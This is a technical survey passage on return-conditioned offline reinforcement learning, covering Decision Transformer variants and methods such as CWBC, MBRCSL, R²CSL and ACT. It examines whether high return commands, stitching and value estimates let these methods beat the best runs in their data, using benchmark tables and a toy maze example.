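In *Decision Transformer*, Chen and colleagues varied the commanded return over a wide range and plotted the average return the model achieved. The two were highly correlated on every task, and on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker they matched almost exactly over much of the range. Chen and colleagues also claimed, based on these results, that the model extrapolated beyond the data on the game Seaquest. The project page makes the same claim for another game, Q*bert.

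The benchmark scores give the claim little support, since the model did slightly worse than plain imitation on Q*bert and only slightly better on Seaquest. The commanded returns were 2,500 on Q*bert and 1,450 on Seaquest, about five times the best in the data, so the best recorded returns were about 500 and 290.

It is doubtful that the model's scores, 2,216 and 1,129 game points, are four times the best recorded returns, as they appear to be. Plain imitation, which was given no target return, scored 2,464 and 969, and it is hard to believe that it would beat the best of the runs it copied by a factor of three to five.

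The reported extrapolation probably comes from comparing game points with clipped rewards. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) note in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* that every reward in this Atari replay data is clipped to lie between −1 and 1, so a recorded return counts rewards, not points. Hitting an enemy in Seaquest earns at least 20 points, so the model's average of 1,129 points amounts to at most about 56 rewards, while the best recorded run collected about 290. Most rewards in Q*bert are worth 25 points or more, so the model collected roughly 90 rewards there, compared with 500 in the best recorded run. In matching units, the model's average fell far short of the best recorded return in both games.

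In an experiment on context length, Chen and colleagues also commanded a return of 14,000 on Q*bert, about 28 times the best recorded return. The score was 25.1 instead of 15.1, but with standard deviations of 18.1 and 11.4 over three training runs, they did not consider the difference significant. One would expect this from a model that ignores further increases in the command.

### Why one network crashes and another does not

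The most direct study of out-of-range commands is *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Nguyen, Zheng and Grover. They suspected that the Decision Transformer stays steadier than RvS under high commands because it receives the return as a separate token, which its attention layers can give no weight. RvS takes the state and the command as a single input and can't easily separate them.

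To test this, they built a Decision Transformer that combines the state and the return into one token. Its performance followed the commanded return closely and fell quickly once the command left the range of the data. The ordinary Decision Transformer's performance therefore seems to stay steady because the model ignores the commanded return.

The training data also matter. RvS handled high commands when trained on Walker's medium and medium-expert data, but its performance dropped sharply with the medium-replay data, where most runs have low returns.

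Nguyen and colleagues also compared four commands for RvS on the Walker datasets: 80% of the best recorded return, 100% of it, an expert's return, and twice an expert's return. The 80% command worked best on the medium data, and the 100% command worked best on the other two datasets. They used the expert's return on every dataset, whereas Emmons and colleagues had tuned the command in the environment. The table compares the scores from the two approaches.

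| Data | RvS, tuned command | RvS, expert command | DT, expert command | RvS with the fix, expert command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 41.6 | 16.2 | 42.5 | 42.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 38.0 | −0.4 | 34.5 | 40.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 60.2 | 56.6 | 59.9 | 62.9 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 73.5 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 87.7 |
| Walker, medium | 71.7 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 73.6 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 60.0 | 54.0 | 53.4 | 72.8 |
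| All nine datasets | 71.7 | 64.6 | 66.7 | 76.5 |

The clearest breakdown is on HalfCheetah, where RvS did slightly worse than a random policy on the medium-replay data. On Hopper's medium-replay data, however, the expert command gave a better score than the tuned one, so a high command does not always hurt performance.

The fix in the last column, *ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning* (CWBC), sorts the runs into 20 bins by return and draws more often from the high bins, without discarding the poor runs. It also adds a penalty that applies only to the top 5% of runs. Training raises all the labels in such a run by a random amount, enough to lift the starting label to at least the best recorded return, and penalizes the model if it no longer predicts the recorded actions. In the maze, Run 2 might get a starting label of 7 or 10 instead of 5, and the penalty would still train the model to go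 to P.

The penalty adds training examples for returns higher than any in the data, and all of them train the network to act like the best recorded runs. A command of 10 in the maze would then produce Run 2 and earn 5. Most of the improvement came from the penalty. RvS averaged 73.1 with the penalty alone, 61.7 with the weighting alone and 76.5 with both. Cloning the top 10% of runs averaged 74.0, so RvS with both changes does about as well, with a clear lead only on the medium-replay data. The Decision Transformer gained less from CWBC, rising from 66.7 to 71.9.

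A simpler fix would be clipping, which replaces any command above the best recorded return with that return. Nguyen and colleagues object that clipping rules out extrapolation, whereas their penalty still allows it because it is only one term in the loss. The penalty's weight controls this trade-off. Without the penalty, the performance crash recurred, and a weight ten times the default also hurt performance.

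As evidence that the model uses this room, Nguyen and colleagues report that CWBC earned returns "much higher than the best return in the offline dataset" on the Atari games Q*bert and Seaquest. But its scores convert to about 2,700 and 660 game points, or roughly 110 and 33 rewards, again well below the 500 and 290 rewards of the best recorded runs. Nguyen and colleagues say that CWBC does not achieve the ideal of matching any commanded return, and they leave open whether strong generalization beyond the data is possible.

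### Sweeps with newer models

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) starts from the claim that a Decision Transformer cannot make its actual return match the commanded one. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, measured the mismatch. They commanded returns in steps of 100 between the lowest and highest on D4RL's scale, ran each model 30 times per command, and computed the root mean squared difference between the commanded and achieved scores. Averaged over the nine locomotion datasets, the error was 21.4 for the Decision Transformer and 18.6 for the return-aligned version. They saw almost no response to the command on HalfCheetah, where Chen and colleagues had reported a near-perfect match, possibly because the two groups used different datasets.

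Suppose the commands are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A model that follows the command perfectly up to its usual score and then levels off has a smaller error than a model that ignores the command and always gets that score.

| Medium data | Usual DT score | Error if it ignores the command | Error if it follows up to that score | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 42.6 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
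| Hopper | 67.6 | 33.8 | 10.6 | 16.1 |
| Walker | 74.0 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 30.7 |

The error on HalfCheetah is almost the same as that of a model that ignored the commanded return, while the Hopper model clearly responded to its command. One possible reason is that HalfCheetah runs never end early, so a single agent's runs probably have similar returns, and the network learns little from their labels about how to get a different return. Even a model that followed the command perfectly up to its usual score would have a large error on this sweep, because many of the commands are above that score.

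Removing the best runs from the training data is a fairer way to test out-of-range commands. Those runs show that higher returns are possible, so the environment cannot explain a shortfall. In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the highest-return runs from Hopper's and Walker's medium-replay data, then commanded returns near and above the best remaining run. The Decision Transformer often missed its target where few runs remained. A version that generates several actions and checks them with a value estimate came closest to the commanded return, including near and above the remaining maximum. Pei and colleagues attribute this to the check, which picks the highest-valued candidate when the command is out of reach. They report the results only as curves, so it is hard to tell whether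 the model beat the best remaining run, or by how much.

Yang and Zhang also analyzed commands above every return in the data for their own method, which adds a training term that penalizes the model if a higher command leads to an action with a lower estimated value. For a command above every recorded return, the imitation part of the loss has no examples, so only the added term applies and the model picks the recorded action with the highest estimated value. Under idealized assumptions, including that the data contain every action in every state, they proved that the resulting policy is the best one that uses recorded actions. This raises the limit from the best recorded return to the best stitched return, but the improvement comes from the learned values, not the high command.

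### Choosing the command at run time

A command can also go out of range in the middle of a run. *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (Ding, Che and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot on a staircase that makes one bad move and can no longer earn its command in the steps that remain. In the maze, a robot told to earn 5 might wander into B by mistake. Its command is then 6, but the only recorded run through B never got out.

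Their solution is to stop counting down from the first command and choose a new one in every state. The model predicts the distribution of returns from the present state $s$ and finds the threshold

$$\theta_\delta(s) = \max\{\, r : P(R \ge r \mid s) \ge \delta \,\}$$

It then conditions on earning at least that much, which for $\delta = 0.1$ means a return in about the top tenth of what the state usually leads to. By Bayes' rule, each action becomes at most $1/\delta$ times (here, ten times) as likely as under the behavior policy, so the model never takes an action that the behavior policy would not take. Ding and colleagues also proved that the model's average return is at least the behavior policy's.

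On Walker, they compared this rule to two others, using the same trained model.

| Command | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest return in the data | 69.4 | 77.3 | 110.2 |
| Counting down, as in a Decision Transformer | 72.2 | 78.1 | 109.6 |
| New threshold in every state | 80.6 | 82.3 | 111.0 |

The threshold also protects against some lucky returns. In the earlier choice between a sure 0.9 and a gamble, only 5% of recorded attempts returned 1, so the threshold is 0.9. The policy then takes the sure action about 91% of the time and averages 0.83, compared with 0.1 when the command is 1. In the example with two gambles, 18% of attempts returned 1, so the threshold is 1 and the policy averages 0.5, as before.

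Resetting the command can also produce some stitching. In the three-state example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the threshold is 0 in the starting state $s_0$ and 1 in $s_2$. The policy earns 1 whenever it reaches $s_2$, so it averages 0.5 from $s_0$, where every recorded run earned nothing. But resetting the command doesn't find the stitched route in the maze, because the threshold of 5 in S sends the robot to P and along Run 2.

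Lee and colleagues had used a similar idea a year earlier to train one Decision Transformer on 41 Atari games. A single command would not suit games with such different scores, so the network predicts a distribution of returns at every step and the program samples the command from it. Before sampling, the program adds a bonus for high returns to the log-probability of each return $R$:

$$\log P(R) + 10 \cdot \frac{R + 20}{120}$$

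The constants cover returns from −20 to 100, which includes most of the clipped returns in the data. A return 30 points higher gets about 12 times the weight, so the program picks it only if the network gives it a reasonably high probability. Chen and colleagues' weighting for shortest paths worked the same way.

The resulting model played at 126% of human level, compared with 101% for the training data. Both figures are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. The 101% figure summarizes the training data as a whole, so the model improved on typical recorded play but not necessarily on the best run in any game.

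The shared range causes another problem, because some games have no recorded run near the top of that range. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (Tatematsu and Wachi, 2025) replaces the bonus with the share of recorded episodes with each return that came from expert play, computed separately for each game. It also shifts the network's predicted returns toward the recorded distribution when the two differ. The paper reports higher scores across many games without further training.

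Other recent systems also use a model to set the command. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) describes a system that makes decisions about sending notifications. It predicts quantiles of the future return from the history so far, and the operator picks a quantile instead of a specific return, which keeps the command close to returns that actually occur. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes two methods that replace the hand-set command with a learned one. Autotuned Decision Transformer derives it from value estimates, and Reinformer uses a regression that gives more weight to higher returns.

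Another option is to let the user ask for "more than" a given return. *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this by giving the model an extra input on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart. Ordinary commands produced roughly the return requested, but fell slightly short at the high end. With the extra input set to "more than", the model usually earned only marginally more than the number given.

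### Designs that should score above the best in the data

Some problems involve a single decision, such as proposing a molecule or the shape of a wing. The data consist of past designs and their scores, and the user asks for a design with a higher score than any of them. There are no steps to stitch together, so exceeding the best recorded score requires a new design. Nguyen and colleagues adapted their weighting of runs from a method for problems of this kind.

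Continuing a trend can work in a simple case. Suppose a design is a single number $x$ with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its true score is also $x$. The best of a thousand past designs would score about 3.2. A model that has learned this linear relationship would respond to a command of 5 with $x = 5$, which would score 5.

Three things can spoil this result. If measurement noise varies as much as the designs' true scores, designs with a measured score of 5 have an average true score of only 2.5, and a model commanded to reach 5 will propose designs that average 2.5. If the learned slope is slightly wrong, the resulting error grows in proportion to the command. And the relationship may stop being linear beyond the data, as when a wing becomes so long that it snaps.

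The theory identifies similar factors. In *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) start with many unscored designs and a smaller set with noisy scores. They learn a scoring function from the small set, use it to label the large one, and train a diffusion model, which generates examples by gradually removing noise, to produce designs with a given score. They prove that the scores of the generated designs move closer to the target. The improvement depends on the strength of the reward signal, how far the target takes the model from its data, and how much is lost by leaving the region the data cover. Their experiments also relate the strength of extrapolation to the quality of the samples.

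*Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) gives a guarantee that doesn't need a separate scoring function. Classifier-free guidance trains one network both with and without the target score as input, then amplifies the difference between its two outputs. The bound on the shortfall still grows with the mismatch between the recorded designs and those that would achieve the target. Neither result guarantees that commanding an arbitrarily high return will work.

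*Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models* (2024) trained a diffusion model to produce a simulated four-legged robot's movements for a given return, then commanded a return outside its training range. The model earned more reward than it did without a command, and came close to a baseline model for which the same command was in range. But many more of its runs ended early, which the paper attributes to the larger corrections that guidance makes when the desired reward is far from the data.

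## Training changes that make stitching possible

Asking a return-conditioned model for a higher return has not clearly made it outperform its training data, so several groups have changed the training instead. Most kept the basic method and added one component. They usually judge the result by the improvement over a Decision Transformer. Beating the best return in the training data is a harder test, and only a few of these experiments allow that comparison.

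### Imagined runs from a learned world model

The ceiling depends on which runs the data contain, so adding better runs should raise it. Zhou and colleagues did this with a method they call model-based RCSL, or MBRCSL:

1. Find the highest return in the recorded data.
2. Train a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state and the reward from the present state and action.
3. Train a second network to imitate the recorded behavior from the present state alone.
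4. Let the imitator act inside the world model, starting from recorded starting states. Keep an imagined run only if its predicted return exceeds the recorded maximum.
5. Train an RCSL policy on the imagined runs that remain, and command the highest return among them.

In the maze, the imitator has no information about how it reached J, so it sometimes arrives by the quick route through A and leaves by the short one through G. This stitched route earns 7. Every other run it can produce earns 5 or less, so the filter keeps only copies of the stitched route.

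Zhou and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze where a ball has to roll to a goal. Half the recorded runs reached the goal by a long detour. The other half followed the short route but stopped partway. The best recorded return was 71.8 and the average was 40.7.

| Method | Average return | Standard deviation over four training runs |
|---|---|---|
| MBRCSL | 91.5 | 7.1 |
| MOPO, dynamic programming with a world model | 77.9 | 41.9 |
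| Decision Transformer | 57.2 | 4.1 |
| Cloning the top 10% of runs | 54.0 | 9.2 |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 34.8 | 24.9 |

MBRCSL's result is one of the clearest cases of a return-conditioned policy beating the best run in its data. It still fell short of the 137.9 scored by the best run in the earlier dataset from this maze, which includes the short route. RCSL fell well short of that score even when trained on the earlier dataset, so part of MBRCSL's shortfall probably comes from the final policy network rather than the imagined runs.

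The return label added little once the data contained stitched runs, since simply imitating those runs was almost enough. When Zhou and colleagues trained other methods on the same imagined runs, plain cloning averaged 83.0, which also beats 71.8, a Decision Transformer averaged 79.8, and CQL averaged 49.0.

Zhou and colleagues also used three simulated robot-arm tasks that each have two phases, such as opening a drawer and then grasping the object inside. Some recorded runs cover only the first phase. The others start with the first phase complete and attempt the second, which is worth 1 point. The best recorded return is therefore already the maximum, so these tasks test whether a model can succeed from the true start, from which no recorded run earned a point.

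| Task | MBRCSL | Plain cloning | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it in a tray | 48% | 7% | 22% | 0% |
| Open a drawer and grasp the object | 51% | 38% | 11% | 0% |
| Close one drawer, open another and grasp | 68% | 61% | 34% | 0% |

No run can earn more than 1 here, so the rule of keeping only returns above the recorded maximum cannot apply literally. Presumably the filter kept the imagined runs that succeeded. Plain cloning did well on both drawer tasks because the clone, like the imitator in MBRCSL, takes only the current state as input and can switch from one kind of run to the other.

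On the pick-and-place task, the method's success fell to zero when Zhou and colleagues replaced its world model with a simpler one, and also when they replaced its imitator with either of two simpler ones. They suspect the simpler imitators could represent only one typical action per state, which would keep them from switching between runs.

The filter has two other weaknesses. First, it favors runs whose return the world model overestimates, and in a world with chance events it would also favor lucky runs. Zhou and colleagues list random environments as an open problem. Second, the imitator must produce a good run by chance before the filter can select it. In the four-state example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, where a good run requires a long streak of rare actions, that would take about ten billion imagined runs for a horizon of 20 steps, which is impractical even though imagined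 runs are easier to produce than real ones.

### Goals and returns taken from other runs

Another option is to keep the recorded runs and change their labels. Ghugare and colleagues did this for models that receive a goal. Their method, *temporal data augmentation*, first groups similar recorded states. Each ordinary training example contains a state, an action and a goal that the run reached later. Half the time, the method replaces that goal. It finds a state in the same group as the original goal, usually from a different run, and uses a state reached later in that run as the new goal.

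For example, the method can combine a run that goes up from Bottom through Crossing with one that goes through Crossing to Right. This gives the training example "at Bottom, with the goal Right, go up", which is missing from the recorded runs.

Ghugare and colleagues proved that one such replacement approximates the goals reached by a policy that switches once from one recorded behavior to another. The proof assumes that an action is about equally likely to lead to either of two nearby states, and it doesn't cover routes that need several switches.

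Across ten environments, the augmentation improved success rates by up to a factor of 2.5. RvS improved on five of the six mazes with ordinary state readings and on all four tasks with camera images, while the Decision Transformer improved on three of the four image tasks. The method measures similarity by straight-line distance between states. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close by this measure, so the method can borrow a goal from across the wall and create a training example with a route that doesn't exist. Results improved further when Ghugare and colleagues gave the grouping step information about which parts of the state hold the agent's position.

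One of the four image tasks was the room with two keys, the only test that used returns.

For return-conditioned models, Taku Yamagata and co-workers proposed the Q-learning Decision Transformer (QDT). It learns a value for each action by Q-learning, replaces the recorded returns-to-go with these values, and trains an ordinary Decision Transformer on the result. In the maze, the label on the move from S to A rises from 4 to 7, and the one on the move from A to J rises from 5 to 8. A command of 7 then matches a label in the data and leads the robot along the stitched route.

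In practice the learned values contain errors, which carry over into the labels the model trains on. *Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that QDT averaged 53.1 on six locomotion datasets, while the Decision Transformer averaged 61.7. On three ball mazes, QDT scored higher in the smallest (57.3 against 18.1) but lower in the medium one (13.3 against 31.7) and the large one (31.0 against 35.7).

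### Commanding the best return seen from each state

A Decision Transformer starts with a target return supplied by the user and subtracts each reward it receives. Reinformer, a model by Zhuang and colleagues, predicts the target instead. At each step, it predicts the highest return-to-go that the data support from the current state, then predicts an action from the state and that return. It does not use the rewards received.

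Ordinary regression would predict the average return-to-go. To get close to the maximum, Zhuang and colleagues used *expectile regression*, which penalizes errors in one direction more heavily. If $g$ is the recorded return-to-go and $\hat g$ the prediction, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} m\,(g-\hat g)^2 & \text{if } g \ge \hat g \\ (1-m)\,(g-\hat g)^2 & \text{if } g < \hat g \end{cases}$$

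With $m = 0.5$, this is ordinary regression. With $m = 0.9$, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. In room J, where the recorded labels are 6 and 9, the best prediction is $6 + 3m$, which gives 7.5 for $m = 0.5$, 8.7 for $m = 0.9$ and 8.97 for $m = 0.99$. Zhuang and colleagues proved that the prediction approaches the highest recorded return-to-go as $m$ approaches 1 and never exceeds it.

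Liu and colleagues worked out what a model gains from this kind of command. The ceiling at the best recorded return follows from the consistency condition, under which the command falls by exactly the reward received. Their method, reinforced RCSL (R²CSL), drops that condition. In state $s$ at step $h$, it commands

$$f^\star(s,h) = \text{the highest return-to-go of any recorded run that was in } s \text{ at step } h$$

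Their Theorem 4.1 shows that, in deterministic worlds, this policy earns at least as much on average as any RCSL policy whose command comes from the data and obeys the consistency condition. In the starting state, the model copies the first move of a run with the highest label. The rest of that run is one of the recorded continuations from the next state, so the new maximum is at least as high as what that run went on to earn. If another run earned more from that state, the model switches to it. The rewards collected so far plus the current command can therefore rise as the model acts, but never fall.

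Liu and colleagues illustrate the gain with a world that has one state, three actions and three steps. Each recorded run repeats a single action. The table lists the reward for each step, with the return-to-go in parentheses.

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 70 (80) | 0 (10) | 10 (10) |
| Always action 2 | 65 (81) | 15 (16) | 1 (1) |
| Always action 3 | 40 (75) | 20 (35) | 15 (15) |

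Ordinary RCSL can earn at most 81. R²CSL conditions on a return of 81 at the first step and copies action 2, which earns 65. The highest label at the second step is 35, so it takes action 3, which earns 20. It takes action 3 again at the last step and earns 15. The total is 100, well above the best recorded return.

It is still not the best stitched return, since taking action 1 and then action 3 twice earns 70 + 20 + 15 = 105. R²CSL misses this because the label on action 1 at the first step is 80, which includes the poor finish of that run. The invented maze has the same problem. The highest label in S is 5, so the robot takes the long route through P and earns 5, no more than the best recorded run. Theorem 4.1 guarantees only that the learned policy is at least as good, and here the two policies tie.

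Liu and colleagues also object to expectile regression. At the second step of their example, the labels are 10, 16 and 35, and expectile regression with $m = 0.9$ predicts 31, which no run earned. They prefer *quantile regression*, which can return the recorded 35. The objection matters for a lookup table, but a neural network would probably give much the same output for 31 as for 35. In their tests on nine locomotion datasets, the two versions had similar average scores, 65.3 and 66.9 with an RvS-style network and 76.5 and 76.4 with a transformer.

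A simulated ball world gives cleaner evidence of stitching. Some recorded runs went from the left straight to the goal, and the rest started at the bottom and moved up without reaching it. R²CSL could reach the goal from the bottom, which no recorded run had done, but only with a suitable setting. When the successful runs from the left made up 10% of the data, a setting of 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed. When they made up only 1%, R²CSL needed a setting of 0.99.

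### When the best return was luck

Taking the maximum over recorded returns works worst when outcomes are random. In the earlier choice between a sure 0.9 and a gamble, the highest recorded return is 1, and a model conditioned on that return averages 0.1. More data make the problem worse when high returns come from rare luck, because the data are more likely to include such a return. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy their method aims for can be arbitrarily far from optimal in random environments, and leave the problem open.

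Setting $m$ below 1 gives some protection. If the behavior policy picks the two actions equally often, expectile regression predicts about 0.92 with $m = 0.99$ and about 0.99 with $m = 0.999$. The first prediction is close to the sure return, so a network would probably take the sure action, while the second would probably lead it to take the risky one. A high $m$ therefore helps the model find rare good continuations, as in the ball world, but also makes it aim for returns that depend on luck. This may partly explain why Reinformer sometimes did worse with $m = 0.999$, which Zhuang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to extreme returns.

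### Shorter memory

A model given the path so far tends to continue it, as the Decision Transformer did in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' walled-plane experiment. Giving the model a shorter history may therefore help with stitching.

The Elastic Decision Transformer of Wu and colleagues adjusts the length of its history as it acts. According to Zhuang and colleagues, the model uses expectile regression to estimate the highest achievable return for several history lengths, then acts using the length with the highest estimate. It therefore keeps a long history when its past behavior was good and shortens it when that behavior was poor.

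The Elastic Decision Transformer's reported gains are small. It averaged 76.4 on the nine locomotion datasets, against 74.7 for the Decision Transformer. Six of its nine scores come from the paper by Wu and colleagues, and the other three come from reruns by Zhuang and colleagues, who developed a competing method. In Zhuang and colleagues' maze tests, it did about as well as the Decision Transformer on the ball mazes and never reached the target in two medium-sized ant mazes. It also still needs a starting command from the user. For the mazes, Zhuang and colleagues used the highest return in the data, which they say may have hurt its scores.

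Reinformer's own tuning results support the basic idea. In tests of histories from 2 to 20 steps, long ones worked better on data from good policies and short ones worked better on poor data. The setting chosen for the ant mazes was two or three steps.

### Value estimates in the label

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *ACT*, replaced the return label with an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the usual behavior in that state:

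$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The method first learns $Q$ and the state value $V(s)$ by dynamic programming, using only recorded actions. It then labels each recorded action with its advantage and trains a transformer to predict actions from the history and that label. A separate network, trained by expectile regression, predicts the highest advantage available in each state, which the transformer receives as its command at run time.

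Averaging over outcomes corrects for luck. In the example with the sure thing and the gamble, the state is worth 0.5 under the recorded behavior. The sure action has an advantage of 0.4 and the gamble −0.4, so the model picks the sure action when commanded to get a high advantage. In the example with two gambles, which no return command could solve, the good gamble has an advantage of 0.72 and the other −0.08, so the model takes the good one every time.

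Averaging also produces stitching in the maze, even without a maximum in the backup. Half the recorded moves from J lead to a return-to-go of 9 and half to 6, so J has a value of 7.5. Counting back from J, going from S to A has a value of 5.5 and going from S to P only 3.5. The robot therefore heads for A, then leaves J through G and gets a return of 7. The value of Run 1's quick start reflects only part of the benefit of Run 2's good ending, because J's value averages the two endings.

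By a classical result, the difference between two policies' average returns equals the total advantage the first collects, measured against the second, the reference policy. A model that takes an action with positive advantage at every step must therefore beat the reference policy. If the reference is the behavior policy, this guarantees only a return above the data's average. Gao and colleagues can also set the value learning to approximate the best policy that uses only recorded actions. The highest advantage in every state is then zero, and a model that achieves it everywhere earns the best stitched return.

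Dynamic programming can also estimate advantages from single moves, whereas a return-to-go requires the whole rest of the run. The Decision Transformer did much worse when Gao and colleagues cut the recorded runs into chunks. They report that ACT stitches effectively and performs about as well as leading offline reinforcement learning methods. Later work on Q-conditioned maximization (2025) applies a similar idea to reaching goals, conditioning the model on the highest value estimate that the data support.

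### Value estimates in the training loss

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that putting learned values into the command, as QDT does, wastes much of the values' stitching ability. Their method, QCS, adds the values to the training loss, so the model learns both to imitate the recorded action and to prefer actions with a high estimated value.

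To find out when such help is useful, they first compared a Decision Transformer with a policy that takes the action with the highest learned value.

| Body | Expert data: Decision Transformer | Expert data: highest value | Medium-replay data: Decision Transformer | Medium-replay data: highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 91.4 | −4.1 | 36.6 | 52.8 |
| Hopper | 110.1 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 92.1 |
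| Walker | 109.2 | −0.2 | 66.6 | 91.2 |

The value-based policy did better on the mixed data and collapsed on the expert data. Kim and colleagues traced the collapse to a lack of variety in the expert's actions. In a given state, those actions are nearly identical and have nearly identical values, so a network can fit them by learning that every action in that state is equally good. They checked this in a small simulation of a car on a line, where they could compute the true values. The network gave almost the same value to every action after training on near-optimal actions, but learned roughly the right values after training on more varied ones.

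QCS gives the value term less weight as a recorded run's return rises, so the model mostly imitates good runs and relies more on the value estimates when it learns from poor ones.

Kim and colleagues compare their scores directly with the highest recorded return, which most papers don't do. They report that QCS surpassed it on the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert locomotion data, although in the abstract they claim only that QCS consistently matched or exceeded it. An average over many attempts that beats the single best recorded run is a strong result, but it doesn't show that stitching was the cause. The value term can also favor actions that no run contains, so some of the gain may come from those actions.

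### Which of these methods avoid dynamic programming

One attraction of RCSL is that it needs no backups, and both Zhou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues present their methods as ways to stitch without them. Suppose each method had a perfect lookup table in place of a network. The returns in the two small examples would then be:

| Method | Maze | One-state example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RCSL, best recorded return | 5 | 81 |
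| Highest recorded return from each state (R²CSL) | 5 | 100 |
| Imagined runs (MBRCSL) | 7 | 105 |
| Labels from learned values (QDT, ACT) | 7 | 105 |
| R²CSL after one relabeling pass | 7 | 105 |

MBRCSL gets the best stitched return without any Bellman backups by trying combinations at random. In the one-state example, about one imagined run in 27 would be the best one. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the run, while the computation needed for dynamic programming grows only linearly.

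The basic version of R²CSL also avoids backups, since it only looks up the highest recorded return in each state. As the table shows, this sometimes falls short of the best stitched return and may not even beat the best recorded one. Liu and colleagues therefore add a multi-step version that rewrites the labels, working backward through each run:

$$\tilde g_h^{\,k} = \max\{\, r_h + f^\star_{k-1}(s_{h+1}, h+1),\;\; r_h + \tilde g_{h+1}^{\,k} \,\}$$

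The new label for a move at step $h$ is its reward plus either the highest label that any run had in the next state after the previous pass or the new label of this run's own next move, whichever is larger. In the maze, one pass raises the label to −1 + 9 = 8 on the move from A to J, and then to −1 + 8 = 7 on the move from S to A. In the one-state example, the first action 1 gets the label 70 + 35 = 105.

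Each further pass lets a label take account of one more switch between runs. If a run has $H$ steps, $H - 1$ passes are enough in a deterministic world for the policy to earn the best stitched return. The procedure resembles value iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming that also starts from rough estimates and improves them each round. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from dynamic programming because a pass uses only labels from the previous one, whereas the Bellman equation refers to the optimal value of the next state. But in their appendix they call the procedure "exactly the dynamic programming in deterministic environments".

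The multi-step version therefore amounts to dynamic programming with the results stored as return labels. With a large state space, a network would have to relearn the highest labels after each pass, and its errors would carry over into the next, a weakness RCSL was supposed to avoid. Their benchmark tables cover the basic version and a hybrid with a learned Q-function. The two versions' scores differ greatly in D4RL's ant mazes. The next table gives scores for the medium-sized maze with varied starts and goals.

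| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 0 |
| R²CSL with a transformer, better of two versions | 3.4 |
| Reinformer, best score during training | 10.6 |
| R²CSL with a learned Q-function, better of two versions | 50.2 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 83.5 |

Zhuang and colleagues say that no recorded run in this maze goes all the way from start to goal. Ghugare and colleagues' analysis of D4RL's mazes makes that doubtful, as does the moderate success of cloning only the successful runs in a medium maze. The low scores at the top of the table may therefore reflect difficulty finding the successful runs as much as difficulty stitching.

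Every method that beat the best recorded return, in experiments or in theory, lets an action from one run get credit for what happened next in a different run. The imitator in MBRCSL ignores the steps that led to the current state, temporal augmentation uses a goal from a neighboring run, R²CSL takes the maximum return over all runs through a state, and the value-based methods use backups. A stitched route works only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. Suppose the door from J to G opened only for a robot that had picked up a key in P. If the state left out the key, all of these methods would send the robot through A to a locked door.

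## Adding search and value estimates at run time

Unlike the training methods in the last section, this approach leaves the trained sequence model unchanged and adds a procedure that compares several of its predictions before each action. The procedure looks for the highest return it can find, so the user usually doesn't need to specify one.

### Predicting the whole run

A Decision Transformer predicts only actions. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, trained a transformer to predict everything in a run. Their Trajectory Transformer appeared at about the same time as the Decision Transformer. It treats every number in the records as a separate token. If a state consists of $N$ numbers and an action of $M$, one step takes up $N + M + 2$ tokens:

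$$(s_t^1, \dots, s_t^N,\; a_t^1, \dots, a_t^M,\; r_t,\; R_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward and $R_t$ is the return-to-go. The program rounds each number to one of 100 values, and the network learns to predict each resulting token from the ones before it, as a language model does. The trained network therefore models both the behavior policy and how the environment responds to it.

Language models often generate text by *beam search*, which looks for a probable sequence without checking every possible one. It keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, extends each with every possible next token, keeps the most probable results, and repeats. If the sequence starts with the robot's current state, the search produces a likely continuation of the recorded behavior, and so imitates it. With models trained on expert data, this method scored 104 on Hopper and 109 on Walker on D4RL's scale.

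To find better behavior than the typical run, Janner and colleagues changed how the search ranks its partial sequences. The network still generates states and actions according to their probability. After each complete step, though, the search keeps the partial plans with the highest score, which (leaving out discounting) is

$$\text{score} = \underbrace{\hat r_1 + \dots + \hat r_k}_{\text{predicted rewards so far}} + \underbrace{\hat R_{k+1}}_{\text{predicted return-to-go}}$$

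The robot carries out only the first action of the best plan. It then observes the real next state, and the search starts again from there. By default, the search keeps 256 plans and looks 15 steps ahead.

### A two-step search in the maze

The maze from the beginning is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the model's only input is the current room, and it predicts the average return-to-go recorded there. In J, where the labels are 6 and 9, it predicts 7.5. In B, which Run 3 visited four times, it predicts −5. The search looks two moves ahead with a beam width of two.

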